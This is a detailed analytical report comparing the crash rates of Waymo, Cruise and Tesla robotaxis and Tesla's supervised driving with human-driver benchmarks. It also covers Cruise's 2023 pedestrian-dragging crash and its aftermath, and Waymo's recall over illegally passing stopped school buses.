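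Careful drivers would match Waymo's injury crash rate only if careless drivers accounted for at least 82 percent of the crashed vehicles, or 74 percent without the underreporting correction. That is hard to believe, because many crashed vehicles were hit by another driver. Waymo's cars therefore probably have fewer injury crashes than sober, attentive people driving in the same places, though nobody can say how many fewer.

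### Waymo's model of a careful driver

Waymo also compares its software with NIEON, a simulated driver who is "non-impaired" and has "eyes on the conflict". *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company uses this model before it removes the human driver.

Each test begins with another road user doing something surprising, such as running a red light. Waymo's engineers take these scenarios from human crashes and near-crashes, their own test driving, and expert knowledge of the area. They run the software in simulation, mostly using sensor data recorded on a test track, and then put the model driver in the same situation. The model driver reacts after a delay fitted to human data. The engineers simulate it braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keep the best result.

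The engineers then compare the software with the model on collisions and the risk of serious injury. They group the scenarios by type of conflict and by the other party involved, such as a cyclist or a car. The software must do at least as well as the model in each group overall, though it may do worse in a single scenario.

The model driver is a demanding standard, because no real driver watches the road all the time or knows, when choosing which way to swerve, how it will turn out. In reconstructions of real fatal crashes, the model driver removed 84 percent of the serious injury risk when responding to someone else's mistake. According to Waymo's hub, its software avoided 82 percent of simulated collisions in the same role, in reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The two percentages are not comparable, because one measures injury risk and the other counts collisions.

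The tests do not produce a crash rate, because Waymo does not weight the scenarios by how often they occur. Suppose the software crashes in 10 of 1,000 scenarios. If a car meets each of those ten situations once every million miles, it will average one such crash every 100,000 miles, but if it meets each one once every 100 million miles, it will average one every 10 million miles. There is no matching human rate either, because nobody has logged miles driven by people who are always alert.

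The tests also leave out sensor failures and conflicts that the robotaxi initiates, which Waymo examines by other methods. A good result therefore shows that the software reacts well to other people's mistakes, but not how often it makes its own.

### Drivers of recent cars

A robotaxi is a fairly new car, so some of its advantage could come from the vehicle rather than the software. The larger Swiss Re study of insurance claims addressed this with a second benchmark limited to cars from model years 2018 to 2021. According to Waymo, its fleet had 86 percent fewer property damage claims and 90 percent fewer bodily injury claims than those newer cars, compared with 88 and 92 percent fewer than cars of all ages.

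These figures imply that the newer human-driven cars had roughly 14 percent fewer property damage claims than the whole population (0.12 ÷ 0.14 = 0.86) and 20 percent fewer injury claims (0.08 ÷ 0.10 = 0.80). Newer equipment can therefore explain only a small part of Waymo's advantage. People who drive newer cars may differ in age or income, so even that small part may not all come from the equipment. Cars sold in 2026 could do better than the 2018 to 2021 models.

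### Ride-hail drivers

A robotaxi most directly replaces a ride with an Uber or Lyft driver. Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI) led a benchmark study of such drivers in San Francisco. UMTRI's *Groundbreaking new approach to generating human-driver benchmarks* (2023) explains that national data could not supply this benchmark because they cover only police-reported crashes and their mileage figures do not identify comparable streets.

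Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* covers 5.6 million miles of ride-hail driving recorded between 2016 and 2018. UMTRI followed a large fleet with simple equipment and found 36.2 crashes per million miles. Virginia Tech followed a small fleet with more precise equipment and found 50.5. Some cars belonged to both fleets, so the researchers could compare what each method detected. Cruise then used its own statistical model to correct for missed crashes, which raised the rate to 64.9.

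A simplified example shows how such a correction works and how it can go wrong. Say one method detects 20 crashes among the shared cars, the other detects 10, and 5 appear in both lists. The first method caught half of what the second caught, so it probably caught half of everything, and the true total is about 40. If the researchers miss one of the five matches, the same calculation gives 50. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, Joyce Chen and Steven Shladover of the University of California, Berkeley, raise this worry about double counting. They also object that the study used a higher crash rate for the whole city than it had found with high confidence in a smaller area.

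Most of the 64.9 crashes per million miles were minor. Only 11.8 involved a pedestrian, a cyclist, or an impact of at least 5 miles per hour.

Chen and Shladover calculated a rate of 15.5 crashes per million miles for Uber from filings on 139 million miles of trips. This was slightly above Waymo's 14.1. Cruise's driverless cars had far higher rates up to August 2023, at 58.6 for its unpaid service and 63.9 for its paid one. Together, the two services had 44 crashes in 727,000 miles, or 60.5 per million. The table compares Waymo and Cruise with each available estimate of the human rate for crashes of any severity.

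| Human benchmark for San Francisco | Crashes per million miles | Waymo (14.1) | Cruise (60.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police reports, corrected for unreported crashes | 10.5 | 34% higher | 5.8 times as high |
| Uber's filings | 15.5 | 9% lower | 3.9 times as high |
| UMTRI fleet | 36.2 | 61% lower | 67% higher |
| Virginia Tech fleet | 50.5 | 72% lower | 20% higher |
| Both fleets, after the correction | 64.9 | 78% lower | 7% lower |

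The human estimates differ by a factor of six, mainly because they count different things. Sensors record bumps that a driver would never report. Cruise, which supported the Michigan study along with its owner, General Motors, adopted the highest figure. In *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco*, Cruise claimed 65 percent fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers. That claim implies about 23 crashes per million miles, far below the rate Chen and Shladover found for Cruise.

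Uber only encouraged its drivers to report crashes, so the true human rate is probably above the Uber benchmark of 15.5, which would make both companies look better by comparison. *Public Safety*, a chapter by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, shows how much reporting may vary. Lyft reported twice as many collisions per trip as Uber across California, and the regulator had set no common rules for what to report. Lyft's mileage was redacted, so nobody could calculate its rate per mile.

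Chen and Shladover probably also pushed Uber's rate up by counting every Uber crash in San Francisco but only the miles of trips that began and ended there. A crash in the city on the way to the airport, which is outside the city limits, would count without the trip's miles.

The reporting problem should affect injury crashes less. Someone alleged an injury in 24 percent of the Uber crashes, a rate of 3.7 per million miles, which is close to the 3.98 in San Francisco's police records for 2022. Waymo's current rate in the Bay Area is 0.67, 82 percent lower than Uber's. The Uber data are years older and include the first months of the pandemic, but those differences don't easily explain such a large gap.

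### Involvement or fault

Waymo's main results include every crash its cars were in, whoever caused it. Counting only the crashes its cars caused would make the company look better. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was the main contributor in 5 of the 64 driverless crashes they counted, and possibly in 5 more. The car was stationary before 28 of the 64 crashes.

The ten crashes give Waymo a rate of 0.2 per million miles. Comparing that with human drivers requires an estimate of how often people are to blame for their own crashes. Cruise assumed half the time, because most crashes involve two vehicles and one driver is usually mainly responsible. Half of the IIHS rate of 4.06 is about 2.0 per million miles, which makes Waymo's rate 90 percent lower. But Uber named the driver as the primary cause in only 23 percent of the crashes in its filings, and with that share Waymo's rate would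 be 79 percent lower. Companies have an interest in the result when they assign blame for their own drivers' crashes or describe those of their own robotaxis.

Judging drivers by fault also leaves out part of what makes a good driver. A person who sees a car drifting across the center line and moves over has avoided a crash that would have been entirely the other driver's fault. Waymo (2020) similarly said that safety methods focused on how a system can avoid blame do not fully test whether it responds reasonably to other people's unreasonable actions. A stationary car may also bear some blame if it stopped abruptly or in a dangerous place.

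Crash involvement is a better main measure than fault because it doesn't require anyone to assign blame and it reflects crashes avoided through defensive driving. Fault is useful for deciding what a company should fix.

### Crashes with nobody aboard

A robotaxi often drives empty, between passengers or to its depot, while a human-driven car always has at least one person in it who can get hurt. In the IIHS sample, the car was empty in 31 of Waymo's 64 driverless crashes. Of those 31 crashes, 81 percent caused only property damage, compared with 55 percent of the 33 crashes with people aboard.

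These figures allow a rough correction. In 15 of the 33 crashes with occupants, someone was hurt or it was unclear whether anyone was. At that rate, all 64 crashes would have included about 29 such crashes instead of 21, nearly 40 percent more. Raising Waymo's injury rates by that proportion lowers the IIHS result from 81 to 74 percent and the hub's from 82 to about 75 percent. The correction could be well off in either direction because the sample is small and empty cars may drive at different times and in different places.

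Waymo replies that its injury count includes people outside its cars, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed are 82 percent below the human benchmark, the same reduction as for injuries. This is a good reply, because if empty cars explained much of the injury result, the injury reduction should be clearly larger than the airbag reduction. The two reductions match less closely than they appear to, though, because only the injury benchmark is corrected for underreporting.

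Having fewer people at risk distorts the comparison, but it is also a real benefit, as Teoh and colleagues point out. Extra traffic could cancel that benefit. Waymo argues that total driving would have to rise by more than 80 percent before its service increased crashes, but that threshold doesn't follow from an 80 percent lower crash rate. At the hub's rates, a robotaxi could drive 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile it replaces before injury crashes rose (3.77 ÷ 0.67). But if it replaces a walk, a bus ride or a trip that nobody would have taken, it adds to car crashes from the first mile. The effect depends on which trips robotaxis replace, and crash rates don't measure that.

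### Koopman's objection to averages

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that being safer than the average human driver is not enough, even if the comparison is accurate, partly because the risk may shift to other people. For example, a fleet could cut total deaths from 100 to 50 while raising pedestrian deaths from 20 to 30.

Waymo's figures show no such shift between kinds of road user. Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists are each more than 80 percent below the benchmark. But the hub does not break these results down by age or disability, so a higher risk to children or wheelchair users could go unnoticed.

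Koopman's other reason is that a good overall safety record doesn't excuse careless driving. A surgeon who saves hundreds of patients is still responsible for operating drunk on one, and running a red light is still wrong even if the robotaxi's fleet has prevented many other crashes. Chen and Shladover describe a related proposal by Koopman's team, under which a company would not be liable if its car had reduced the risk as an attentive and unimpaired "reasonable human driver" would have. They add that it is unclear how to apply this test in practice. Waymo's model driver could help apply it to crashes that someone else started, but not to the robotaxi's own mistakes.

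Waymo's researchers accept part of the argument. In their first crash comparison, Kusano and colleagues wrote that a crash rate below the general driving population's does not by itself establish the absence of unreasonable risk.

The strongest reply is that waiting can lead to more harm. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation study that modeled this choice, in which introducing automated vehicles when they are only slightly safer than people prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. If a fleet really has about a quarter of the human injury rate, keeping it off the road until it never drives carelessly means accepting crashes it would have prevented.

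That reply is convincing against a demand for perfection, but it covers only total harm. It doesn't justify excusing a particular dangerous act or ignoring a group whose risk has gone up. A regulator can let a fleet with a low injury rate keep operating and still make the company fix a car that turns across cycle lanes without checking for cyclists.

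## The safety claims of Cruise and Tesla

Cruise and Tesla have also claimed that their cars crash less often than human drivers. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, made the claim about its robotaxis in 2023 and lost its permits for driverless service in California later that year. Tesla bases its claim mostly on privately owned cars with a human supervising, and it has run robotaxis without an employee on board only since January 2026. Outsiders have had much less data to check these claims than to check Waymo's.

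### Cruise's first million miles

By February 2023, Cruise's cars had driven a million driverless miles, nearly all in San Francisco. Cruise (2023) compared their collisions with those of human ride-hail drivers in the city and raised its estimates later that year, when its research partners finished the human benchmark. The last column below shows the number of collisions implied by each revised percentage.

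| Collisions compared | First claim | Revised claim | Human rate per million miles (revised) | Cruise collisions implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 54% fewer | 65% fewer | 64.9 | 23 |
| Cruise's car the primary contributor | 92% fewer | 94% fewer | 32.45 | 2 |
| Meaningful risk of injury | 73% fewer | 74% fewer | 11.76 | 3 |

Cruise listed 36 collisions in that million miles but counted only 23. It explained that its sensors could register the tap of a hand, so it counted only collisions that the equipment in the human study would also have detected. That is reasonable, but Cruise decided which collisions to leave out. If all 36 were counted, Cruise's rate would be about the same as the 36.2 collisions per million miles that the simpler of the study's two sets of equipment recorded for human drivers.

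The same 23 collisions fit the first claim, which used a human rate of roughly 50 per million miles. The improvement from 54 to 65 percent therefore seems to have come entirely from a higher estimate of the human collision rate.

The injury figures were too small to show much. With three collisions, an exact Poisson interval for the reduction runs from 25 to 95 percent. Only one collision led to a reported injury, when a Cruise car turned left across the path of a speeding driver. One injury in a million miles is consistent with a true rate as high as 5.6 per million, which is above the rate of 3.98 for human drivers in San Francisco's police records. The "primary contributor" result had another weakness, because Cruise judged its own collisions one by one but assumed that human drivers were mainly responsible for half of theirs.

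The million miles also covered a changing product. Cruise's *One million driverless miles* mentions fourteen major software releases since the first driverless ride.

Later evidence was less favorable to Cruise. Chen and Shladover counted crashes through August 2023 and found that Cruise's crash rate was almost four times that of Uber drivers. Teoh and colleagues judged 35 percent of Cruise's reported crashes serious enough that a person might have called the police, compared with 18 to 19 percent for other companies. Cruise's crashes may have been more severe on average, though the companies could also have described similar crashes differently.

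### The crash of October 2, 2023

On August 10, 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) voted 3 to 1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Before the vote, Cruise could charge only at night and in part of the city. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the company agreed to the DMV's request to halve its fleet.

A reporter read 102 public crash reports from Waymo and Cruise, covering roughly 6 million driverless miles, and found that most described low-speed collisions without serious danger (Newsio, September 2023).

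On the evening of October 2, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in downtown San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car was programmed to pull out of traffic after side impacts. It moved off with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to roughly 7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries, which the dragging probably made worse.

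Cruise employees met the DMV, NHTSA and other agencies the next day. They played or tried to play a video of the crash, but they did not tell the officials that the car had dragged anyone. Cruise also left this out of its statements to reporters and its first written reports to NHTSA. The DMV later said it had learned of the dragging from another agency.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm's report, published in January 2024, found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings on October 3. It also found that poor internet connections had probably prevented some officials from seeing the whole video, and that Cruise employees had let it "speak for itself" instead of describing what happened. The firm blamed bad leadership and an adversarial attitude toward regulators, but said the evidence did not establish that employees had intended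 to deceive them.

The company never recovered.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 24, 2023 | The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing |
| October 26, 2023 | Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide |
| November 2023 | Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software, and its chief executive resigned |
| June 2024 | The CPUC approved a $112,500 penalty for withholding information |
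| September 2024 | Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete crash reports |
| November 2024 | Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and agreed to a $500,000 fine |
| December 2024 | General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business |

Cruise also laid off 24 percent of its workforce, according to Wombatech's *Human drivers crash a lot more than Waymo's software, data shows* (2023).

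### What one severe crash says about a rate

The crash was weak evidence about how often Cruise's cars seriously injured people. Cruise had counted roughly 5 million driverless miles by then. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so human drivers would have had about one such crash over that distance. A single crash in 5 million miles is consistent with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to 1.1 per million miles.

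The crash was much stronger evidence of a defect. Every Cruise car with that software could misclassify a collision in the same way and drive off with someone trapped underneath. In its recall filing, Cruise estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even at the higher rate, the defect would add only 0.1 serious-injury crashes per million miles, about half the human benchmark. Cruise's fleet could therefore have had this defect and still injured fewer people per mile than human drivers do.

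A low average crash rate would not have excused leaving the defect in Cruise's cars. The DMV could require a fix before the cars returned without knowing whether Cruise's overall rate was above or below that of human drivers.

### What withheld information does to a record

Leaving out the dragging would not have changed Cruise's crash rate, because the record would have shown one collision with a pedestrian either way. The omission did change the apparent cause. In the incomplete version, a human driver had thrown a woman in front of a robotaxi that braked but could not avoid her. Under Cruise's method, that driver would have been the primary contributor. In the full version, the robotaxi made a separate mistake after it had stopped, when it dragged her.

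A simple count is therefore harder to distort than any measure that depends on the company's written account. If a company leaves the last few seconds out of that account, careful coding like that in the IIHS study will not recover them.

The omission also made Cruise's other reports less credible. The investigations did not show that Cruise had falsified its earlier record, but regulators could no longer assume that its account of a crash was complete. Because Cruise supplies nearly all the evidence about itself, this doubt affects every mile it has reported. On October 3, the day of the meetings, *Cruise ride hail study highlights safety of self driving taxis* (Hope, 2023) still reported the company's favorable comparison.

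### Tesla's claim for supervised driving

Tesla's main claim concerns Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a feature that steers, brakes and changes lanes on highways and city streets. It is a Level 2 system, so the owner has to supervise it.

In November 2025 Tesla reported 715 "major collisions" over more than 3.6 billion miles with FSD in North America, or one every 5.11 million miles, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025). Tesla put the U.S. average at one every 698,781 miles, so by its figures cars using FSD went about 7.3 times as far between major collisions. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* gives the February 2026 figures as 830 major collisions over about 4.4 billion miles. By November 2026 Tesla was claiming nine times fewer major collisions than human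 drivers, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026), a newsletter by Motorhead, a critic of the company.

The two sides of this comparison differ in almost every respect.

| | Tesla's FSD figure | Tesla's "U.S. average" |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | An airbag or similar restraint deploys in the Tesla | Police report a crash and at least one passenger vehicle needs towing |
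| Roads | Wherever owners choose to use FSD | All roads |
| Vehicles | Teslas new enough to run FSD | Vehicles of all ages, on average more than 12 years old |
| Who drives | Software, with a human supervising | A human |

#### How the definition changes the ratio

Tesla calculates the U.S. average by dividing all the miles driven in the country by the estimated number of vehicles in tow-away crashes. In many of those vehicles the airbags did not deploy, and some had almost no damage.

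For 100 two-car crashes that each leave at least one car needing a tow, the U.S. average counts all 200 cars. If all 200 were Teslas and an airbag deployed in 80 of them, Tesla's method would count only those 80. The same drivers in the same crashes would look 200 ÷ 80 = 2.5 times safer under Tesla's definition.

Correcting for this would raise the U.S. average from 698,781 to about 1.75 million miles per major collision, and FSD's advantage would fall from 7.3 times to 2.9. If airbags deployed in 120 of the 200 cars instead of 80, the advantage would be 4.4 times. Both counts are invented, so neither result is an estimate of FSD's true advantage, but the example shows that the definition alone could account for much of the claimed advantage.

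Tesla replies that the tow-away data are the closest match among the government's sources. Using all police-reported crashes would be worse because most cause only property damage, and using only fatal crashes would be too narrow. Tesla also says that its assumptions could bias the average in either direction. One of them does make Tesla look worse by comparison, because the human figure leaves out crashes not reported to the police, though people probably report most crashes serious enough to need a tow truck.

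Tesla gives separate U.S. averages for highways and other roads, but the government data do not divide crashes this way. Tesla assumed that the country's collisions are split between the two kinds of road in the same proportion as those of manually driven Teslas. It estimated the national rate of minor collisions similarly, so these U.S. averages partly reflect crashes by Tesla owners.

#### Teslas with and without the system

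Tesla is right that the comparison with manually driven Teslas is more valid. The same sensors record collisions in both groups, so both counts use the same definition of a collision. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence it prepared for European regulators, compares FSD on Tesla's latest hardware with manually driven Teslas that have features such as automatic emergency braking. The highway result comes from the trade site EVWire.

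| Type of road | Major collisions with FSD, 2025 | FSD's miles on this type | Manual miles on this type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 45% fewer | 63% | 46% |
| Arterial | 69% fewer | 11% | 10% |
| Urban collector | 50% fewer | 22% | 33% |
| Local street | 40% fewer | 4% | 11% |

These reductions are large, but much smaller than the 86 percent implied by the comparison with the U.S. average. They are also calculated separately by road type. Pooling all roads would exaggerate FSD's advantage because FSD does more of its driving on highways.

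The FSD and manual groups still differ within each type of road. Tesla acknowledges that it did not control for traffic, weather, time of day or maneuver difficulty, and it describes the results as associations rather than proof of cause. An owner might use FSD on a clear afternoon and drive manually in a snowstorm. The latest hardware is also found only in newer cars, and Tesla does not say it limited the manual group to cars of the same age.

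In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, the safety engineer Koopman (2025) also criticizes the November report for counting a crash against FSD only if the system was active within five seconds of impact. The federal order uses 30 seconds. If FSD steers into a bad position and the owner takes control eight seconds before the crash, Tesla does not count the crash against FSD. The company says that five seconds allows for the time a driver needs to recognize a hazard and take control. Koopman adds that a very severe crash can destroy the equipment that reports it, and that Tesla publishes no separate figure for deaths.

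Koopman concludes that the data cannot show whether FSD makes driving safer or more dangerous, which is fair for the November report. The breakdown by road type makes a benefit more plausible, because the reduction appears on all four types, but unmeasured differences in when owners use the system could still account for much of it. Tesla has the data to attempt a much better test, which would compare the same owners on the same routes, in similar weather, with FSD on and off.

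#### Changes to the method

Tesla's older quarterly reports were harder to interpret. They gave miles per accident with and without Autopilot, the company's simpler driver-assistance system, beside a national average. Armen Hareyan of Torque News reports that Tesla claimed one crash every 6.36 million miles with Autopilot for the third quarter of 2025, compared with one every 702,000 miles nationally. Drivers used Autopilot mostly on highways, while the national figure covered all roads.

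The November 2025 report improved on the older ones by separating highways from other roads and major collisions from minor ones, and by explaining how Tesla had calculated the national average. Like them, it counted collisions regardless of fault. InsideEVs had earlier noted that in more than 35 percent of Autopilot crashes, another vehicle had hit the Tesla from behind.

It is unclear from more recent federal reports whether FSD's record is getting worse. Motorhead counts 414 airbag crashes off the highway from January to September 2026, 186 percent more than a year earlier, and 536 on highways, up 160 percent. He argues that crashes grew faster than mileage. But city driving had risen from 36 to 42 percent of FSD's miles in Tesla's reports, so one would expect the overall average to decline somewhat even if the system performed the same on each street.

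#### The human in the driver's seat

None of these figures shows how FSD would perform alone. If the software made a dangerous mistake every 50,000 miles and the owner corrected 99 out of 100, the car would crash once every 5 million miles. Without the owner, it would crash 100 times as often. A system that made a dangerous mistake every 500,000 miles, with owners who corrected 90 percent of them, would have the same published record.

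Tesla's collision figures do not include how often owners had to intervene, which is needed to tell these systems apart. Tesla tells European regulators that FSD's safety comes from the software, the driver and the driver-monitoring system together, and "is not contingent on flawless performance". This is a good defense of a driver-assistance system, but it is also a reason not to use billions of supervised miles as evidence for driverless service.

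### Tesla's robotaxis with safety monitors

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car as a safety monitor. By November the cars had driven about 500,000 miles and had nine reported crashes. Boshouwers, in *Tesla’s Robotaxis 4 Times More Accident-Prone than Human Drivers*, cites a comparison by the electric-vehicle site Electrek. The robotaxis crashed nine times as often as human drivers, based on one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles for humans. The ratio fell to 3.6 when Electrek adjusted the human figure to one crash every 200,000 miles to account for unreported crashes.

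This comparison counts minor contacts only for the robotaxis. Cummings's figure for Waymo has the same fault, and Tesla's comparison has the opposite one. The robotaxis' 18 crashes per million miles are close to the 15.5 in Uber's San Francisco filings, which also include many minor crashes but cover a different city.

Electrek later compared Tesla's robotaxis with Tesla's own figure for human drivers. Dagens' *Tesla robotaxis crashing far more often than human drivers* (2026) reports 14 robotaxi crashes over an estimated 800,000 miles by mid-January, or one every 57,000 miles. The average American driver has one "minor collision" every 229,000 miles, so the ratio was again about four. That is probably too high, because the robotaxi crash reports include a car backing into a pole, while Tesla's examples of low-severity collisions are impacts that nearly set off an airbag. However, the monitors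 may have prevented other crashes, which would make the software look better than it was.

CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026) reports that two of the 14 crashes involved minor injuries. Tesla first reported one of that summer's crashes as property damage only, then changed the entry five months later to an injury with hospitalization. Anyone who downloaded the file in the meantime would have had the wrong severity for that crash.

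### Tesla's driverless record

Tesla began removing the monitors on January 22, 2026. In July it announced more than 380,000 driverless miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). But by Motorhead's count, the federal file lists three driverless crashes in May and three in June. All six may have been trivial, but outsiders have no fixed definition of "notable" to check them against.

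Driverless mileage then grew quickly, passing 1 million miles by September 3, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026), and 3.1 million by October 18. Tesla now publishes a Robotaxi Safety Report with its mileage in each city and an estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed over the same distance. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) sets out the results. The last column below gives the chance of a count of zero if the robotaxis crashed exactly as often as Tesla estimates human drivers would.

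| Outcome | Tesla's count | Tesla's estimate for human drivers | Chance of zero at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes injuring someone | 0 | 9.1 | 0.01% |
| Airbag crashes | 0 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| Pedestrian or cyclist hit | 0 | 0.52 | 59% |

The result for pedestrians and cyclists is not evidence of better driving, because human drivers would probably have hit nobody over that distance either. The airbag result is moderately good evidence. The injury result looks strongest, but its count of zero depends on a restrictive rule.

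Tesla counts an injury only if the robotaxi made the first contact. Tesla's example of an excluded crash is one in which a vehicle hit an SUV and pushed it into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign, and someone in the SUV went to a hospital. Excluding such crashes is reasonable when measuring the harm robotaxis cause, but the figure for human drivers then needs the same restriction. Tesla's estimate for human drivers works out at 2.9 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's published figures imply about 3.3 for human drivers in Austin, counting every injury crash they are in. The two rates are so close that Tesla's estimate probably includes crashes in which the human driver was the one hit.

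A September incident in Dallas is harder to reconcile with Tesla's count of zero. A Tesla robotaxi drove over a pothole at about 29 miles per hour with two riders inside, and one of them reported seeking medical care. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* shows that the federal report classifies the incident as a minor injury with hospitalization. Tesla may have excluded it because an employee was on board, because it does not consider hitting a pothole a collision, or because nobody confirmed the injury.

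Adding both cases gives two injury crashes against 9.1 expected, a reduction of 78 percent, with a range of 21 to 97 percent allowing for chance. Tesla's driverless cars therefore seem to have had fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark predicts, but it is less clear how well that benchmark suits their driving. All 43 robotaxi crashes in the federal file happened off the highway, and the median speed just before the crash was 1 mile per hour, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026), which its publisher says was written with AI. A service that stays on slow streets should have fewer injuries than drivers who also use fast ones.

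Tesla's record looks less favorable when crashes of every severity are counted. Motorhead counts 24 driverless crashes through September over nearly 2 million miles, or about 12 per million, with nine in August and six in September. Mileage was also growing fast, so those monthly counts do not show that the cars were getting worse. Dagens gives Waymo about one crash every 98,000 miles, or 10 per million, but Waymo drove most of those miles when the federal order still required reports of almost any contact. Tesla's driverless crashes all fall under the later, narrower rules. Under the same rules, Tesla's rate would probably exceed Waymo's by more than these figures suggest.

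Some Teslas are in neither the driverless record nor the robotaxi file. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) notes that federal data listed eight crashes involving the Cybercab, a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals, in the two months after Tesla opened rides in it. AutoGuide divides them into four in the robotaxi service, all at 5 miles per hour or less, and four in test cars with steering wheels and human drivers. Tesla reports the test cars as Level 2. One test-car crash happened at 53 miles per hour and two others caused injuries, but Tesla's driverless safety report leaves out all the test cars' miles and crashes.

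### Redacted accounts and missing miles

Until May 2026 Tesla withheld the written accounts of its robotaxi crashes as confidential business information, so a reader could see that a robotaxi had hit a fixed object at low speed but not why. Other companies black out parts of their accounts, but Koopman wrote that none redacted as much as Tesla.

The explanation of some crashes changed when the accounts became public. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* (2026) describes two that happened while a remote operator was driving. In July 2025 an operator took control after a monitor asked for help, and drove the car over a curb into a metal fence. In January 2026 another operator hit a construction barricade at about 9 miles per hour. By November Motorhead had found five such crashes. In four, the robotaxi had stopped or could not continue on its own before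 the remote operator took over. Tesla had reported the automated system as engaged in all five, and in two it had not marked a remote operator on the form.

These crashes belong in the service's record, since passengers and other road users face the same danger whoever is steering. Someone judging the software would need the written accounts to separate them from other crashes. Motorhead found no comparable crash in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox. Tesla still redacts the accounts for its Level 2 cars, including those of the four Cybercab test crashes.

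The lack of mileage figures is a more basic obstacle. Carrier Management reports that IIHS found 50 potentially police-reportable crashes for Cruise from 2021 to 2024, 10 for Zoox and 10 for all the remaining companies apart from Waymo. If Zoox's cars drove 2 million miles in that time, they had 5 such crashes per million miles, somewhat more than the human rate of 4.06. If they drove 5 million, they had 2 per million, about half the human rate. California has published Zoox's test mileage, but only for that state, while the federal crash reports cover the whole country.

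Outsiders can now roughly estimate the crash rate of Tesla's driverless cars, because the company publishes their mileage for Austin, Dallas, Houston, Orlando, Tampa and Miami. They still have to match crashes through September with mileage through October 18, and they cannot adjust for the streets the cars drove on. Tesla's report excludes miles driven with a monitor on board, so the other 19 crashes in the robotaxi file have no matching mileage. It also omits the San Francisco Bay Area, where Tesla's cars still carry safety drivers, as TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026) explains. California's new mileage reports could supply the Bay Area mileage, but all of Tesla's driverless miles so far have been in Texas and Florida.

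## Incidents that crash rates do not show

The crash rates of Waymo, Cruise and Tesla are all based on reported collisions. A robotaxi that runs a red light and hits nothing adds distance to its company's record without adding a crash, so the published rate improves slightly. The same happens when it stops in front of an ambulance or drives past the cones into a work zone without a collision.

A fleet can break rules often and keep a low crash rate because most violations end without harm. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles a year, illegally passes a stopped school bus 1,000 times, and injures a child in one of those passes. The passes add 0.01 injury crashes per million miles. That would raise Waymo's overall rate of 0.67 by 1.5 percent, which is far too small to distinguish from chance.

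### Stopped school buses

When a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, other drivers must stop and wait, because children may be crossing. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around the front of it and down its left side while students were getting off. NHTSA learned of this from the news and opened an investigation on October 17. NHTSA's opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists one incident and no crashes. The agency noted that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week and judged that similar incidents had probably already happened.

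Austin's school district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 to film vehicles that pass the stop arm. Its bus drivers had not reported any robotaxis, but the Atlanta case prompted the district to review its video, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. By November 20 it had found 19 illegal passes by Waymo robotaxis since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. In one, the robotaxi drove past the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The district's letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), demanded that the company keep its cars off the streets during school bus hours, but Waymo refused.

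Waymo explained the cause in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software is designed to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' behavior. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on because the software classified it as being in the way. Waymo installed a fix on all its cars between November 5 and 17, and on December 10 it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It reported no collisions and linked 12 citations to the fault.

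This fault doesn't account for every pass. Waymo dates the first known case of it to September 22, but Austin's count of passes goes back to August. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine passes since May 2025.

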